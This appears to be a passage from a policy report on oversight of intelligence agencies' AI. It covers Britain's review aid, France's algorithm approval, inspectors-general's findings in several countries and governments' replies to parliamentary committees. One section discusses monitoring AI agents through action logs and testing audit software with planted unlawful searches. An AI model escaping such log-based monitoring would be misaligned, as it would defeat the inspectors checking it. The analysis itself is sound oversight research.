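| What are the effects of errors? | How many messages the classifier misses or wrongly flags | What happens to the senders, and what the ten missed messages contained |
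| Did testers use suitable measures? | Overall accuracy is misleading here | Whether the test messages resembled the live ones |
| Do biases fall on particular communities? | Nothing | The error rates for each language or group |
| Why use AI and not written rules? | Nothing | How a keyword search would do on the same messages |
| Do results feed other systems? | Nothing | Where a flagged message goes next |

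The match between test and live data matters most, because every other figure depends on it. If the classifier wrongly flags 2 per cent of live messages instead of the 1 per cent its developers measured, analysts receive 20,088 flagged messages.

The table also does not show how much flagging fewer messages reduces intrusion. In the Bridges case of 2020, about live facial recognition by South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal considered the fair balance between individual and community. On Janjeva and colleagues' reading, the court took the view that the system materially intrudes on a person's privacy only if it flags the person's face and an officer then reviews the match. On that reasoning, cutting the false-flag rate to a tenth is a large gain for privacy because it keeps about 9,000 messages from being read by a person. Others hold that collecting and processing data is itself the intrusion,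 even if no person reads it. For them little has changed, since the software still went through a million messages. The court also held that a negligible effect on one person does not gain weight because many others experience it too. An agency that accepts this can scan very large populations with little counting against it in the legal balance. Critics of the ruling object that this allows mass surveillance to grow.

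The decision could depend on urgency. Intelligence analysts in an earlier study by the same research centre generally regarded a missed item as the worst mistake, and they tolerated more false flags when time was short. If the ten missed messages might reveal an attack planned for tomorrow, 168 hours of reading shared among thirty analysts could be proportionate. The same amount of reading would be hard to justify in a slow fraud inquiry.

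### France examines the algorithm first

British law has no separate approval process for algorithms. After a judge approves a warrant, the agency may later apply new software to the data it collected without a judge seeing the software first. The agency must still be satisfied that each selection of intercepted material for examination is necessary and proportionate.

France has a stricter rule for algorithms that search connection data for signs of a terrorist threat. A 2015 law allowed its intelligence services to use them. Connection data show who communicated with whom and when, but not what they said. Under article L. 851-3 of the Internal Security Code, an independent commission, the Commission nationale de contrôle des techniques de renseignement (CNCTR), gives its opinion on the algorithm and its detection settings before the Prime Minister authorises it. The commission then has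 permanent, direct access to the algorithm and the data. The first authorisation lasts two months. To renew it, the service must report how many identifiers the algorithm flagged and how relevant they were. To learn who is behind a flagged identifier, the service needs another authorisation, which also requires an opinion from the commission first.

The Prime Minister can overrule the commission, but since 2021 doing so sends the case to France's highest administrative court, which must rule within 24 hours. Except in urgent cases, the intelligence service must wait for the ruling. The technical design is another safeguard. According to the commission's report for 2024, cited in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the government dropped an early plan to put probes on telephone companies' networks. The companies' data go instead to an office under the Prime Minister, so the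 intelligence services never handle the full stream. The commission considers this separation essential.

The French renewal rule requires a service to use live results to produce the figures that matter most in the worked example, whereas the British aid leaves the choice of measure to the agency and the reviewer. But the French rule covers only this technique, while IPCO's scope of interest extends to any AI used with surveillance powers. The commission's opinions on particular algorithms are also secret, so outsiders can't tell how often it has found faults.

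Parliament made the technique permanent in 2021, according to the Sénat, and Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* reports that a 2024 law allowed an experimental algorithm against foreign interference. In June 2025 a Constitutional Council decision forced the government to revise the legal framework. During the debate on the revision, a National Assembly committee adopted *Amendement N° CL25* (Iordanoff, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2026), which would send Parliament's intelligence delegation reports with examples of the algorithms in use. That delegation, the Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (2026), announced in May that it had been able to examine the algorithms itself.

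### How far the British method can be trusted

The aid's main weakness is that it relies on the agency's own answers. A reviewer who follows it reads documents and questions staff, but none of its questions requires anyone outside the agency to run the model on test data. This is risky because an agency can withhold problems or give incorrect answers, as MI5 has done. MI5 knew by 2016 of serious problems in how it stored intercepted data, and internal documents compared parts of the system to the "Wild West", yet it told neither ministers nor IPCO for years. IPCO identified the failings in 2018, and its inspectors then spent 48 days at MI5, with help from the panel. In the Agent X affair, according to Computer Weekly's account of the BBC's reporting, IPCO rewrote a critical draft report after MI5 gave it assurances that turned out to be incorrect.

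The panel has never used its legal power to demand documents and information. Calder argues that the arrangement works because it rests on trust, and that more formality would only make it bureaucratic. She has a point, because technical staff may speak more freely to a colleague than to an investigator. Caroline Wilson Palow of Privacy International, one of the campaign groups that took MI5 to a tribunal over the stored data, replies that overseers "must verify, not trust alone". Judging by the MI5 case, she is right. The panel could verify the classifier and still keep the relationship informal by holding a set of test messages that the agency had never seen and asking to watch the classifier sort them.

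The aid also has no thresholds, so an agency cannot fail. Reviewers ask in the overall evaluation whether data volumes are "minimal" and testing "adequate", and two careful people could answer differently about a tool whose flags are 99 per cent wrong. A fixed limit would not suit every case, since the same error rate may be tolerable in a kidnapping and indefensible in a routine inquiry. But without one, reviewers' own opinions may influence their answers. Janjeva and colleagues cite an experiment in which legal experts' policy preferences appeared to affect whether they judged an action proportionate. As a compromise, the agency could state before deployment what share of flags it expects to be relevant and at what level it would stop using the tool, so that inspectors could hold it to those figures.

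The panel also has only six members, and IPCO contracts each for 20 days a year, or 120 days in all, though Calder works more than her allotted time. If a third of that time goes to inspections, the members have about 40 days a year to cover some 600 public authorities. IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024, so most must happen without a panel member. The panel can reach more authorities by training inspectors and judges, and it has developed a three-level AI course for them. IPCO received £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4 per cent less than the year before, and warned that further cuts could make its inspections less frequent or less thorough.

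Critics object that half the members come from the world they advise on. At least two had careers at GCHQ. This overlap is hard to avoid, because few people without such a career would know how an interception system works, but it makes it more important that outsiders can see the panel's advice. Ian Brown, a consultant on internet regulation, suggests that members could appear before the Intelligence and Security Committee, in private where necessary.

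### Language models and agents

The panel wrote the aid for "data-driven" models. These include language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text, but many of the questions suit a tool that makes one kind of prediction. If an agency uses a language model to summarise intercepted conversations, a summary may leave out the sentence that clears the speaker or include something nobody said. Neither mistake fits neatly into a count of false positives and false negatives. A reviewer would have to compare a sample of summaries with the recordings and decide which omissions matter.

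Questions about training data are even harder to answer. OpenAI collected 45 terabytes of text from the open web to train GPT-3, an early language model, according to Janjeva and colleagues. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT's use of personal data, partly because it found no proper legal basis for the training. A reviewer who asks an agency where such a model's training data came from will learn at most what the supplier chose to share.

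IPCO's scope of interest already covers tools that generate text, including any that help officers write warrant applications. An invented detail in an application could mislead the judge before any surveillance begins. The aid has no question about this use, but reviewers can adapt its question about whether staff understand a model's limits.

The aid fits agents worst. Agents are AI systems that choose and carry out a series of steps by themselves. If an officer asks one to find a suspect's associates, it might search phone records, open a bulk dataset and then look up the people it finds there. How many people's data it touches depends on what each step turns up, so nobody can state the number in advance. The aid's closest question is whether human judgement is involved when a result triggers further collection or another AI tool. No question deals directly with which databases the system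 may open by itself, or when it must stop and ask. Inspectors would do better to start with the record of what the agent did. If the agency keeps a full log, an inspector can compare each search with the warrant without understanding how the model works.

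## What inspections of intelligence agencies' AI have found

Few review bodies have published anything about intelligence agencies' AI, and those that have do not describe particular systems. The inspectors-general of Australia and New Zealand both looked into the subject and were largely reassured. The strongest criticism came from Dutch reviewers, who examined an older kind of automated search tool.

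### Two reassuring reviews

On 24 January 2024 Christopher Jessup, a former judge who was then Australia's Inspector-General, wrote to the heads of the six agencies he oversaw about their use of AI. The agencies included the domestic security service, the foreign intelligence service and the signals intelligence agency. He opened a preliminary inquiry, which an Inspector-General uses to decide whether he may investigate something further and whether he should. According to *Preliminary Inquiry* (Jessup, 2024), he also aimed to understand what AI would mean for his own office and to "provide assurance that the agencies are operating AI systems legally". The last aim is odd, because he did not yet know whether they were.

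His staff sent written questions to each agency, followed up where they needed more, and finished on 19 April, about twelve weeks after they started. The office could also have used the stronger powers of a full inquiry, in which the Inspector-General can compel people to answer questions, demand documents and take evidence under oath. According to IGIS's *Corporate Plan 2026-27* (2026), the office also has direct access to the agencies' premises and systems and can retrieve and check information independently. Jessup does not mention any test of an AI system.

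Jessup found no concerns about legality, propriety or human rights, and saw no need to investigate further or to change how his office worked. The agencies mostly used AI to translate and to sort and connect large, messy collections of data for analysts. None used it to act or decide by itself, though a small number wanted to explore more autonomous systems. Some had set up ethics boards, and some used AI to monitor and audit their other AI models. Jessup also found evidence that agencies were checking training data for bias. He considered biased data the most prominent risk, because people can usually recognise and allow for another person's bias but may not notice one that a model has learned.

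Jessup named no system and gave no error rates. He also counted plans in the agencies' favour, crediting them with "implementing or planning" rigorous controls. His three recommendations were that agencies should continue to:

- refine their rules and approval processes for AI, especially if it starts to act or decide more autonomously;
- look for ways to make AI systems more transparent and easier to audit;
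- work with government policymakers so that laws on AI remain applicable to intelligence work, or don't preclude it.

An agency could follow all three without changing anything, since each is to continue what it already does. The last is a surprising request from an overseer. Jessup's reason was that the new ethical and legal frameworks for AI mostly concern services to citizens and fit covert work badly. He may be right, but the agencies needed little encouragement to argue against rules that would restrict them.

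New Zealand's Inspector-General, Brendan Horsley, carried out a longer and more extensive review. He oversees the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS) and the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), which handles signals intelligence. In August 2024 he published a research report on AI regulation, the likely uses of AI in intelligence and the difficulty of overseeing them. He then wrote a classified report on the two agencies' AI systems and how the agencies assess, approve and deploy them. *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026) summarises the classified report for the public and leaves out technical capabilities and operations.

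Horsley first had to decide what would make an agency's use of AI unlawful, because New Zealand's intelligence law does not mention AI. He concluded that lawfulness depends on what the agency does with the tool. Testing a tool on dummy data needs no authorisation. Using AI to help with covert surveillance in a private place needs a warrant, but the warrant authorises the intrusion, not the AI itself. On this approach, two equally intrusive tools need the same warrant even if one makes many more mistakes.

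Horsley found that both agencies had approached AI cautiously, and he was "reassured to find" that neither had enabled AI to make decisions or relied on its outputs for decisions. They had also set up an advisory group of technical and legal specialists to develop a risk framework and a central record of the systems in use. His criticisms were that guidance on AI was spread across the agencies' document systems and that some documents explained the risks poorly. He wants each tool to have one authoritative, up-to-date source of information that is easy to find. He was told that the agencies were already filling some of the gaps, and he intends to look at the risk framework when it is ready.

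The claim that neither agency relied on AI outputs for decisions depends on what counts as a decision. Horsley says the agencies use AI, for example, to sort large or unstructured data for human analysis. If analysts read only what the software selects, its selection in effect determines what goes unread. In the earlier classifier example, analysts can correct false flags because they see them, but they never see the messages the software missed. Human checking of the outputs therefore protects innocent people better than it protects against missed threats.

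### Reviewers who found fault

The Dutch review committee for the intelligence services, the CTIVD, reported in February 2022 on automated searches of open sources by the country's general and military intelligence services. Their staff used commercial tools that search many sources at once and combine the results, including large collections of personal data. The committee, which by law has direct access to the services' systems, examined the tools, their sources and the services' policies.

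The services relied on a general power in the Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 to consult open sources with few formalities. The committee concluded that this power was too vague a basis for tools that can assemble a detailed picture of someone's life in one search. It wanted Parliament to write a clearer legal basis, and the services to apply stricter safeguards until then. The government agreed that the rules needed tightening but left the legal change to a wider revision of the Act, which has been slow. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 mainly concerned investigations of states that run hostile cyber programmes.

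The Dutch result is not directly comparable with the other two, partly because automated open-source search need not involve machine learning. The CTIVD also asked whether the law was good enough, while Jessup and Horsley mainly asked whether agencies were following the law and behaving properly. An agency can do both even if the law is inadequate. Horsley observed that his country's law does not mention AI, which might have led him to similar criticism had he focused on that question.

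In Britain, the technology chapter of IPCO's report for 2024 described no inspection of a particular AI system. IPCO published its report for 2025 on 29 October 2026. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) reports criticism of GCHQ for losing track of USB sticks, hard drives and other portable storage devices, some of which may contain data from interception or hacking. GCHQ estimates that the missing devices number "in the thousands". It blames the system it used to record them and has since changed its processes.

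The other criticism, which is closer to AI, concerns how GCHQ looks for previously unknown people of interest by analysing data such as who contacts whom. An unnamed internet application worked in an unusual way that GCHQ did not know about, which made this method unreliable. In a small number of cases, GCHQ wrongly linked innocent people to terrorism. On five occasions, officers stopped people at ports or airports, detained them, copied their devices and took their biometric data. IPCO commented that "intelligence can sometimes simply be wrong" and accepted that GCHQ could not have foreseen the fault.

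Martin does not describe the method as AI, but a machine-learning model can fail in the same way if live data differs from its test data. The method would have failed even if GCHQ's written policy had been perfect. An inspector could have caught the problem only by comparing the method's results with the facts about the people it picked out, ideally for each application separately.

### An unfinished review in Canada and a weakened board in Washington

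Canada's inquiry is the most ambitious on paper. On 27 October 2025 Marie Deschamps, the chair of the expert agency NSIRA, notified thirteen ministers, including the Prime Minister, that it would examine how departments define, use and govern AI in national security work. In *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Deschamps (2025) reminds them that NSIRA has a legal right to all the information they hold, even classified and legally privileged material, except Cabinet confidences. She copied in the heads of the spy agencies and the federal police, as well as officials responsible for tax, border control, food inspection and nuclear safety.

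She told them to expect requests for documents, interviews, surveys and access to systems, and added that the review "may also include independent inspections of some technical systems". Such inspections could let NSIRA check the answers departments give. NSIRA intends the results as a baseline for later reviews. The review's status was "In Progress" when NSIRA last updated its page in December 2025.

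The United States has many more overseers, but the one with the clearest brief for privacy in secret programmes, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, lost its quorum in January 2025. The board reviews counter-terrorism programmes, has access to classified information and held a public forum on AI in July 2024. President Trump removed the three members chosen by Democrats, which left one Republican member. The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum, so it could no longer issue reports or start new projects as a board. Two of the removed members sued, and a district judge ruled in their favour in May 2025, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold.

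That left most of the work to inspectors-general inside government departments, several of whom Trump also dismissed that January. A month earlier, the Justice Department's inspector general had published an audit of how the FBI, which is part of the US intelligence community, was adopting AI. The auditors found that the FBI struggled to hire AI specialists and modernise its data systems, and could not always learn from suppliers whether the products it bought contained AI. An agency with that last problem can unknowingly give an inspector an incomplete list of its AI systems.

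### What the reviewers checked for themselves

| Review | How reviewers gathered evidence | Did they describe testing a system? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2024 | Written questions to six agencies, with follow-up | No | No concerns; three recommendations to continue current efforts |
| New Zealand, 2024–2026 | Study of AI rules, then a classified review of the agencies' policies, approvals and systems | Not in the public summary | Cautious use; scattered guidance and weak descriptions of risk |
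| Netherlands, 2022 | Examination of the search tools, their sources and the services' policies | They examined the tools, but the main finding was legal | Legal basis too weak |
| Britain, from 2024 | Questions about AI during ordinary inspections | Not in its technology chapter for 2024 | No findings there on particular systems |
| Canada, since 2025 | Documents, interviews, surveys and system access | Possible, according to the notification letter | Not yet reported |

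Reviewers in Australia relied most heavily on the agencies' own answers. Horsley clearly saw internal documents, because he criticises them, and his willingness to report weaknesses makes his positive findings more believable. But on the most important question, whether staff check what the software produces, he offers only "my impression" that both agencies understand the need. Watching analysts at work or comparing a sample of their reports with the software's output would have given a firmer answer, and he may have done some of this in the classified review.

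Inspectors can be refused documents even where the law gives them access. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to give the Investigatory Powers Commissioner certain assessments, the first time any public authority had refused him documents. The Commissioner challenged the decision and received the assessments in September 2024. The dispute had no reported connection with AI, but an agency could similarly refuse an inspector's request for test results that a supplier regarded as confidential.

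### Cautious agencies, early adoption or shallow methods?

Some evidence suggests that the agencies were careful. Several in Australia set up ethics boards before Jessup asked, and New Zealand's agencies appointed specialists who report to the Inspector-General's office, among others. The agencies also have their own reasons to be careful, since a false lead wastes analysts' time and a leak of secret data through a commercial tool would be disastrous. But much of this evidence comes from the agencies themselves, and the existence of a board shows little about how often it rejects projects. Neither inspector published how many proposals the boards had rejected.

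The agencies' early stage of AI adoption probably explains more. Jessup asked his questions little more than a year after ChatGPT appeared, and gave "the nature of the agencies' current use of AI" as one reason for going no further. In 2026, Horsley still described adoption as being in its early stages. If hardly any AI systems affected decisions, even a thorough inspector would have found little to object to.

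The methods were also too shallow to rule out the problems that worry critics most. Written questions can establish what rules an agency has, but they are a poor way to learn whether, for example, a translation tool drops negatives in one dialect, because the agency may not know. The finding of "no concerns" in Australia is therefore reasonable evidence about policy and the general type of use in early 2024, but very weak evidence about accuracy or bias.

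The explanations predict different things as AI use grows. If earlier inspections were reassuring mainly because agencies were cautious, later ones should stay reassuring even when AI does more. If the main reason was early adoption, faults should start to appear with wider use. If it was shallow review methods, faults should appear when reviewers begin testing, even in systems that passed earlier reviews. Canada could supply the first evidence on shallow methods, but it has no earlier review of the same systems for comparison. Australia could provide better evidence by testing a few of the systems its agencies described in 2024.

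Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the CIA disclosed in April 2026 that it had used AI to produce an intelligence report with no human involvement. The agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects "AI co-workers" in all of its analytic platforms within two years. The article does not cover how the CIA checked the report or who used it, so it may have been a demonstration. Even so, the disclosure weakens the assurance that Jessup and Horsley both relied on, that AI helps analysts while people make the judgements. Ministers and officials base decisions partly on intelligence reports, even though a report is not itself a decision to arrest or bomb anyone.

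The change matters outside the United States because the Five Eyes countries share intelligence. An Australian or New Zealand agency could keep its own AI under close human control and still receive an allied report written by AI. Neither Jessup nor Horsley discusses AI in material from allies in what they have published. An inspector could ask whether incoming reports are labelled when AI wrote them, and what staff must do before relying on an AI-written report.

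Campaigners believe the agencies are already further along. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, lists summarising, translation, sentiment analysis and profiling among the likely uses in Britain. The group argues that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps, that agencies can be exempt from some safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that Parliament should prohibit some uses, especially in automated decision-making. It acknowledges relying on limited public information, other countries' practices and what the tools can do, so its list is a reasonable guess about use and weaker evidence than an inspector's finding. Its legal argument doesn't depend on that guess, because the exemptions are public. Horsley's summary shows that a government can publish somewhat more than Britain does without revealing operations.

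### Inspectors without AI

The overseers have adopted AI more slowly than the agencies. The Australian Inspector-General's office said in its May 2026 transparency statement (IGIS, 2026) that it did not use AI in its oversight work because of its small size, limited resources and national security considerations. It repeated in its corporate plan that it did not use AI for core oversight. Staff had begun limited tests for corporate, policy and legal tasks, with one approved tool on a platform that the Attorney-General's Department supplies. IPCO began exploring possible uses in late 2024 and promised to keep a person in the loop and not hand its decisions to AI.

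The Australian office has a large workload. At the end of June 2025 it had 49 permanent staff, and in the preceding year it began 82 inspections and completed 74, according to IGIS's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025). It had recruited fewer people than planned, partly because security clearance takes so long. In June 2026 its remit grew from six agencies to ten. However, it has a seconded technical adviser and prioritises new capabilities when choosing what to inspect.

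Inspectors can test an AI model without using AI themselves. Suppose an agency uses a model to translate intercepted calls. An inspector could pick 300 translations at random and have an independent linguist compare them with the recordings. If 1 per cent of all the translations contained a serious error, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about 5 per cent (0.99^300). Finding none would therefore be good evidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. The test requires access to the recordings and a few weeks of a linguist's time. The inspector also has to choose the sample, because the agency could pick easy calls.

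Random sampling works badly for rare mistakes. The classifier in the earlier example left 989,911 messages unflagged, of which only ten were relevant, so a random sample of 300 would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of including even one of the ten. The unseen test messages suggested earlier would work better. If an expert has judged 100 of them relevant and the classifier flags 90 of those, it probably catches between 83 and 94 per cent of such messages. The test messages would have to resemble real ones, which is difficult when the agency doesn't know what a new threat will look like.

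AI would be more useful to inspectors for reading logs. An agent's log could run to thousands of steps, and software could pick out the searches that seem to fall outside the warrant. But if the software overlooked an unlawful search, the inspector would see no sign of the mistake, which is the same problem the agency's analysts have. Some Australian agencies already use AI to audit their AI, and an inspector who relied on a similar model might miss the same searches. The remedy is again to plant some unlawful searches in a test log and count how many the software finds.

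## Parliamentary reports on AI and security, and how governments answered

Inspectors-general look at how agencies use AI, while parliamentary committees more often advise governments on what AI policy should be. In Britain and Australia, convention requires ministers to reply to them in writing. Comparing a committee's report with the reply shows which proposals the government accepted, which it refused or ignored, and how long it took to answer. The comparison is weaker evidence of implementation, since a government can accept a proposal and never carry it out. It also can't show whether the government would have acted anyway, so what ministers were already planning matters too.

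### Agreeing to existing policy

On 27 March 2026 the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy reported on the strategy the British government had published the previous June. The report discusses AI briefly, mainly in the passages on China and on the technologies Britain should be able to produce for itself. The government replied that it "agrees with many of the recommendations".

Some of that agreement appears to have required no change in policy. The committee urged Britain to invest in partnerships with countries such as Canada, Australia and India, to avoid being squeezed between the United States and China. The government agreed, and added that the recommendation "largely summarises what is set out in the strategy".

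Other agreements are easier to check. The committee doubted whether the new UK Resilience Academy, which is meant to scrutinise the government's emergency plans, would consider sophisticated attacks that use new technologies, and wanted it to test plans against the worst cases in the National Risk Register. The government agreed, and wrote that the academy would convene several expert panels a year to review documents, interview officials and recommend improvements. A later committee can check whether those panels met and what they recommended. But the government already intended the academy to scrutinise plans, so the committee may have influenced the details more than the idea.

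The same doubt applies to reports on military AI. In December 2023, a temporary House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems published *Proceed with Caution*, which asked the government, among other things, to lead efforts for an international ban on AI in nuclear command and control. The government replied in February 2024 by repeating its commitment to keep Britain's nuclear weapons under human political control. The Ministry of Defence had made that commitment in its AI policy of June 2022, before the Lords set up the committee. The commitment also covers only Britain's own weapons, so it is much less than the committee asked for.

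In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025), members chose not to repeat the Lords' work on the ethics of lethal weapons. They asked instead how Britain could develop military AI and put it to use. They found a gap between the ministry's "rhetoric and the reality", and thought that it too often treated AI as a novelty. They wanted the ministry to:

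- find the gaps in its computing, data and AI skills;
- teach more about AI in military education and make it easier for specialists to move between civilian and defence jobs;
- remove the barriers that keep small firms out, such as complex procurement and slow security clearance;
- work with Australia and the United States on shared centres of excellence.

Good evidence supports the recommendation on small firms. Simona Soare of Lancaster University told the inquiry that 75 to 80 per cent of British AI companies were small enterprises or start-ups, and that fewer than one in five lasted four years.

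But the evidence had limits. A sub-committee held hearings in February and March 2024, the July election interrupted the inquiry, and the new committee reported in January 2025, when the testimony was ten months old. The witnesses were three outside experts, three people from the Ministry of Defence, and managers from Lockheed Martin, Leonardo, Anduril, Faculty and Palantir. All five companies sell to armed forces or want to, so they gain if the ministry buys AI faster. They may still be right, and Ukraine's use of AI in the war gave the committee independent support. But a ministry that already wants more AI can easily accept advice like this.

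The committee hoped to influence the Strategic Defence Review, which was under way. The review, published in June 2025, put AI and autonomous systems near the centre of its plans for the armed forces. This may not reflect the committee's influence, because ministers had started the review in July 2024, six months before the committee reported, and the ministry had published its own AI strategy in 2022. The committee acknowledged that the ministry had recognised the need for change in its policy documents, but complained that it had not acted on them. The review is another policy document, so it is poor evidence that the ministry has now acted.

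A possible law on AI offers a clearer test of the committee's influence. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no bill on frontier models. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, published a week later by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. If ministers introduce such a bill, they will have changed their position after the committee reported, though possibly for other reasons.

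### Refusing without saying no

The government's clearest refusal to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy concerned sovereign capabilities, the things a country can make or control without depending on others. The government had made them one of the three pillars of its strategy without defining them. The committee pointed out that the term could mean different things in different industries, and singled out AI as a field in which Britain has talent and "some level of sovereignty will be desirable". It asked for a written definition with different levels of sovereignty, a list of the technologies Britain was seeking to develop, and an order of priority.

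The government replied that it needed "a flexible approach" instead of a strict definition. It argued that a published list would become outdated and might reveal Britain's weak points to hostile states. The first argument is weak, because officials could revise the list every year. The second is stronger, at least against a ranked list, which could show an enemy which foreign supplies Britain most fears losing. But the government already publishes a list of 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI, where it can intervene in foreign investment. It also promoted a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund elsewhere in the reply, and could have explained what it wants the fund to achieve without revealing much more.

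The refusal also affects later scrutiny, because without a definition no future committee can show that the government has failed to build a sovereign capability in AI. The Lords committee on weapons had the same difficulty in 2024, when the government declined its request to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapon systems. The government did promise that its Defence Investment Plan would set out capability priorities for ten years, which gives reviewers something to check. In July 2026, the month after the reply came out, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its own report on technology sovereignty.

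The government did not address the committee's main proposal on China, which was that ministers publish a statement with each new treaty or economic agreement explaining how they had taken national security into account. The committee named espionage, the repression of exiles and "AI-enabled harms" as risks the statement should cover. The government replied with a general account of its China policy, its powers over investment and the Prime Minister's talks in Beijing in January 2026. It gave no argument against the statement that the committee could dispute.

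The government also avoided a firm answer about who should give evidence. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, had declined to send a minister to the inquiry. The committee recommended that every minister responsible for part of the strategy appear when asked, and that the government publish their names beside the commitments they had to deliver. The government supported "the principle of Ministerial accountability" but wanted to decide which minister was best placed to speak. It described an internal system of lead departments and did not offer to publish the names. The department could therefore decline again, and the government could still claim to have accepted the principle.

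Refusals are even harder to find in Australia's reply to its Senate. A select committee on adopting AI delivered its final report in November 2024, with 13 recommendations. The most important called for a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI across the economy, and the committee wanted general-purpose models, such as large language models, to count as high-risk. The Australian Government (2026) replied under seven themes, including safety, workers and elections, without giving a verdict on each recommendation. Its answer on the dedicated law is part of a joint answer to seven recommendations from the final report and several others. The government wrote there that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, and listed existing laws, including those on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination. Readers can infer from the two documents that the government rejected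 the proposed law, but it never said so.

The Australian government accepted that AI could be dangerous but rejected the committee's main legal remedy. It offered an AI Safety Institute with A$29.8 million over four years. The institute will monitor and test frontier models and advise ministers and regulators, but "will not be a regulator". The government also reported the Home Affairs department's view that AI will almost certainly amplify existing national security risks and may create unknown ones. The department is coordinating a group of agencies on AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms.

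In September 2024, two months before the committee reported, the government consulted on mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI. The committee asked it to continue in the same direction. In December 2025, however, ministers published a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws, and in March 2026 they repeated that policy in their reply to the committee. Anyone who read only the report and the reply could miss this change and assume that the government had always opposed a new law. The case is better evidence of how much influence committees have than most accepted recommendations are, because the committee supported an idea that ministers were already considering and still could not stop them from dropping it.

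The government is preparing a law with safeguards for automated decisions by its departments, as the Senate committee wanted. But in its reply, the government attributes this work to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an earlier inquiry into a programme that used automated calculations to demand welfare repayments, many of them unlawful. The committee may have added some pressure, but it does not deserve the main credit.

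The committee's recommendations on elections show that a government can accept a recommendation without implementing it. In its reply, the government said it had introduced a bill in 2024 to require labels on election material modified with AI, but it did not mention that the bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved before the 2025 election. The government will consider changes after another committee finishes its inquiry into that election.

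### How long replies take

The time a government takes to reply to a report is the easiest part of its response to measure. British departments are expected to answer committees within about two months, and the Australian Senate asks for an answer within three months. The table covers four reports on AI or the cloud systems it runs on, plus the Intelligence and Security Committee's Russia report for comparison.

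| Report | Date | Reply | Time taken | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lords committee on AI in weapon systems | December 2023 | February 2024 | Under 3 months | No definition of autonomous weapons |
| Australian Senate committee on adopting AI | November 2024 | March 2026 | About 16 months | No dedicated AI law |
| Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy | 27 March 2026 | 1 June 2026, public on 24 June | 66 days, or 89 until the public could read it | No definition or list of sovereign capabilities |
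| Intelligence and Security Committee on cloud technologies | Received 5 January 2026 | 6 March 2026 | 60 days | Secret |
| Intelligence and Security Committee on Russia | Received 17 October 2019, published 21 July 2020 | 21 July 2020 | Same day, or 278 days after receipt | No assessment of interference in the 2016 referendum |

A government can reply quickly and still reject a recommendation. The committee that investigated Russia wanted the intelligence agencies to assess whether Russia had interfered in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The government answered on the day the report was published that no such assessment was necessary. It had had nine months to prepare its response. The inquiry began in 2017, according to the Institute for Government, so the findings became public about three years after the work started.

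The idea for the National Security Act 2023 did not come from the Russia report, though a reader could easily credit the committee with the law because the report had called for better legislation against foreign spies. Theresa May, then Prime Minister, had already promised new powers against hostile states in March 2018, after the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury. The committee probably helped to keep attention on the subject.

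Delay probably matters more for AI than for espionage law because AI changes so much in a year. The Australian government replied 16 months after the report, with an election in between. It had already settled its policy in the National AI Plan, so senators could no longer use the reply to influence the plan. A long delay can therefore have the same effect as a refusal, even if nobody intended it. But officials can also use the time to settle a new policy and give a better answer, so the length of the delay alone is weak evidence of bad faith.

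### When both documents are secret

In July 2025 the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) listed cloud technologies among its current inquiries. According to press reports in 2021, Britain's three main intelligence agencies had agreed to store secret material with Amazon's cloud business, partly so that they could make more use of AI. The committee could therefore reasonably ask what happens if the company fails, whether an American court could demand the data, and who else can access it. Outsiders don't know whether the ISC asked these questions.

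The public has only the three-sentence statement in which Starmer gave the dates. For a public report, the 60 days run from publication. A closed report has no publication date, so the government appears to have counted from the day the Prime Minister received it, and it met the limit exactly. The other British replies in the table took longer, apart from the same-day answer on Russia. The government deserves credit for replying on time, but it may have rejected everything in the report.

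Only the committee and the government can compare these two documents. The Intelligence and Security Committee expects the government to explain what it will do about each recommendation, and the Australian reply did not meet that standard. For a closed report, follow-up depends entirely on the committee's members and staff, who have to remember what ministers promised and ask about it again.

That is harder for the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose staff the Cabinet Office controls. In a Commons debate (Hansard, *Lord Mandelson*, 2026), Julian Lewis quoted the committee's latest annual report, which complained of "continued interference by the Cabinet Office". Starmer (2025) responded to the report on the day it came out, 15 December 2025, with a four-sentence written statement, *Intelligence and Security Committee Annual Report 2023 to 2025*. He welcomed the committee's "independent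 and important oversight" and did not mention the complaint.

Andrew Defty, who studies the intelligence services at the University of Lincoln, called the committee's complaints about interference "dynamite" in an interview with The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The Record also reported that officials in the government and the intelligence community have at times complained about the committee's remit to oversee operations. Their criticism has some basis in law, but it does not justify interference with the committee's staff.

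The committee also can't compel witnesses, and the government can refuse to provide a witness the committee wants to hear. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether ministers would let it summon witnesses and punish intelligence officers who mislead it. Starmer's Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied on 1 April that Parliament had designed the 2013 Act to ensure the committee has the access it needs. That may be true of documents, but it is less convincing on misleading testimony, given MI5's false statements about Agent X. Because the committee relies on honest answers, it would have trouble finding out whether the government had kept a secret promise about cloud contracts.

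### When nobody has to reply

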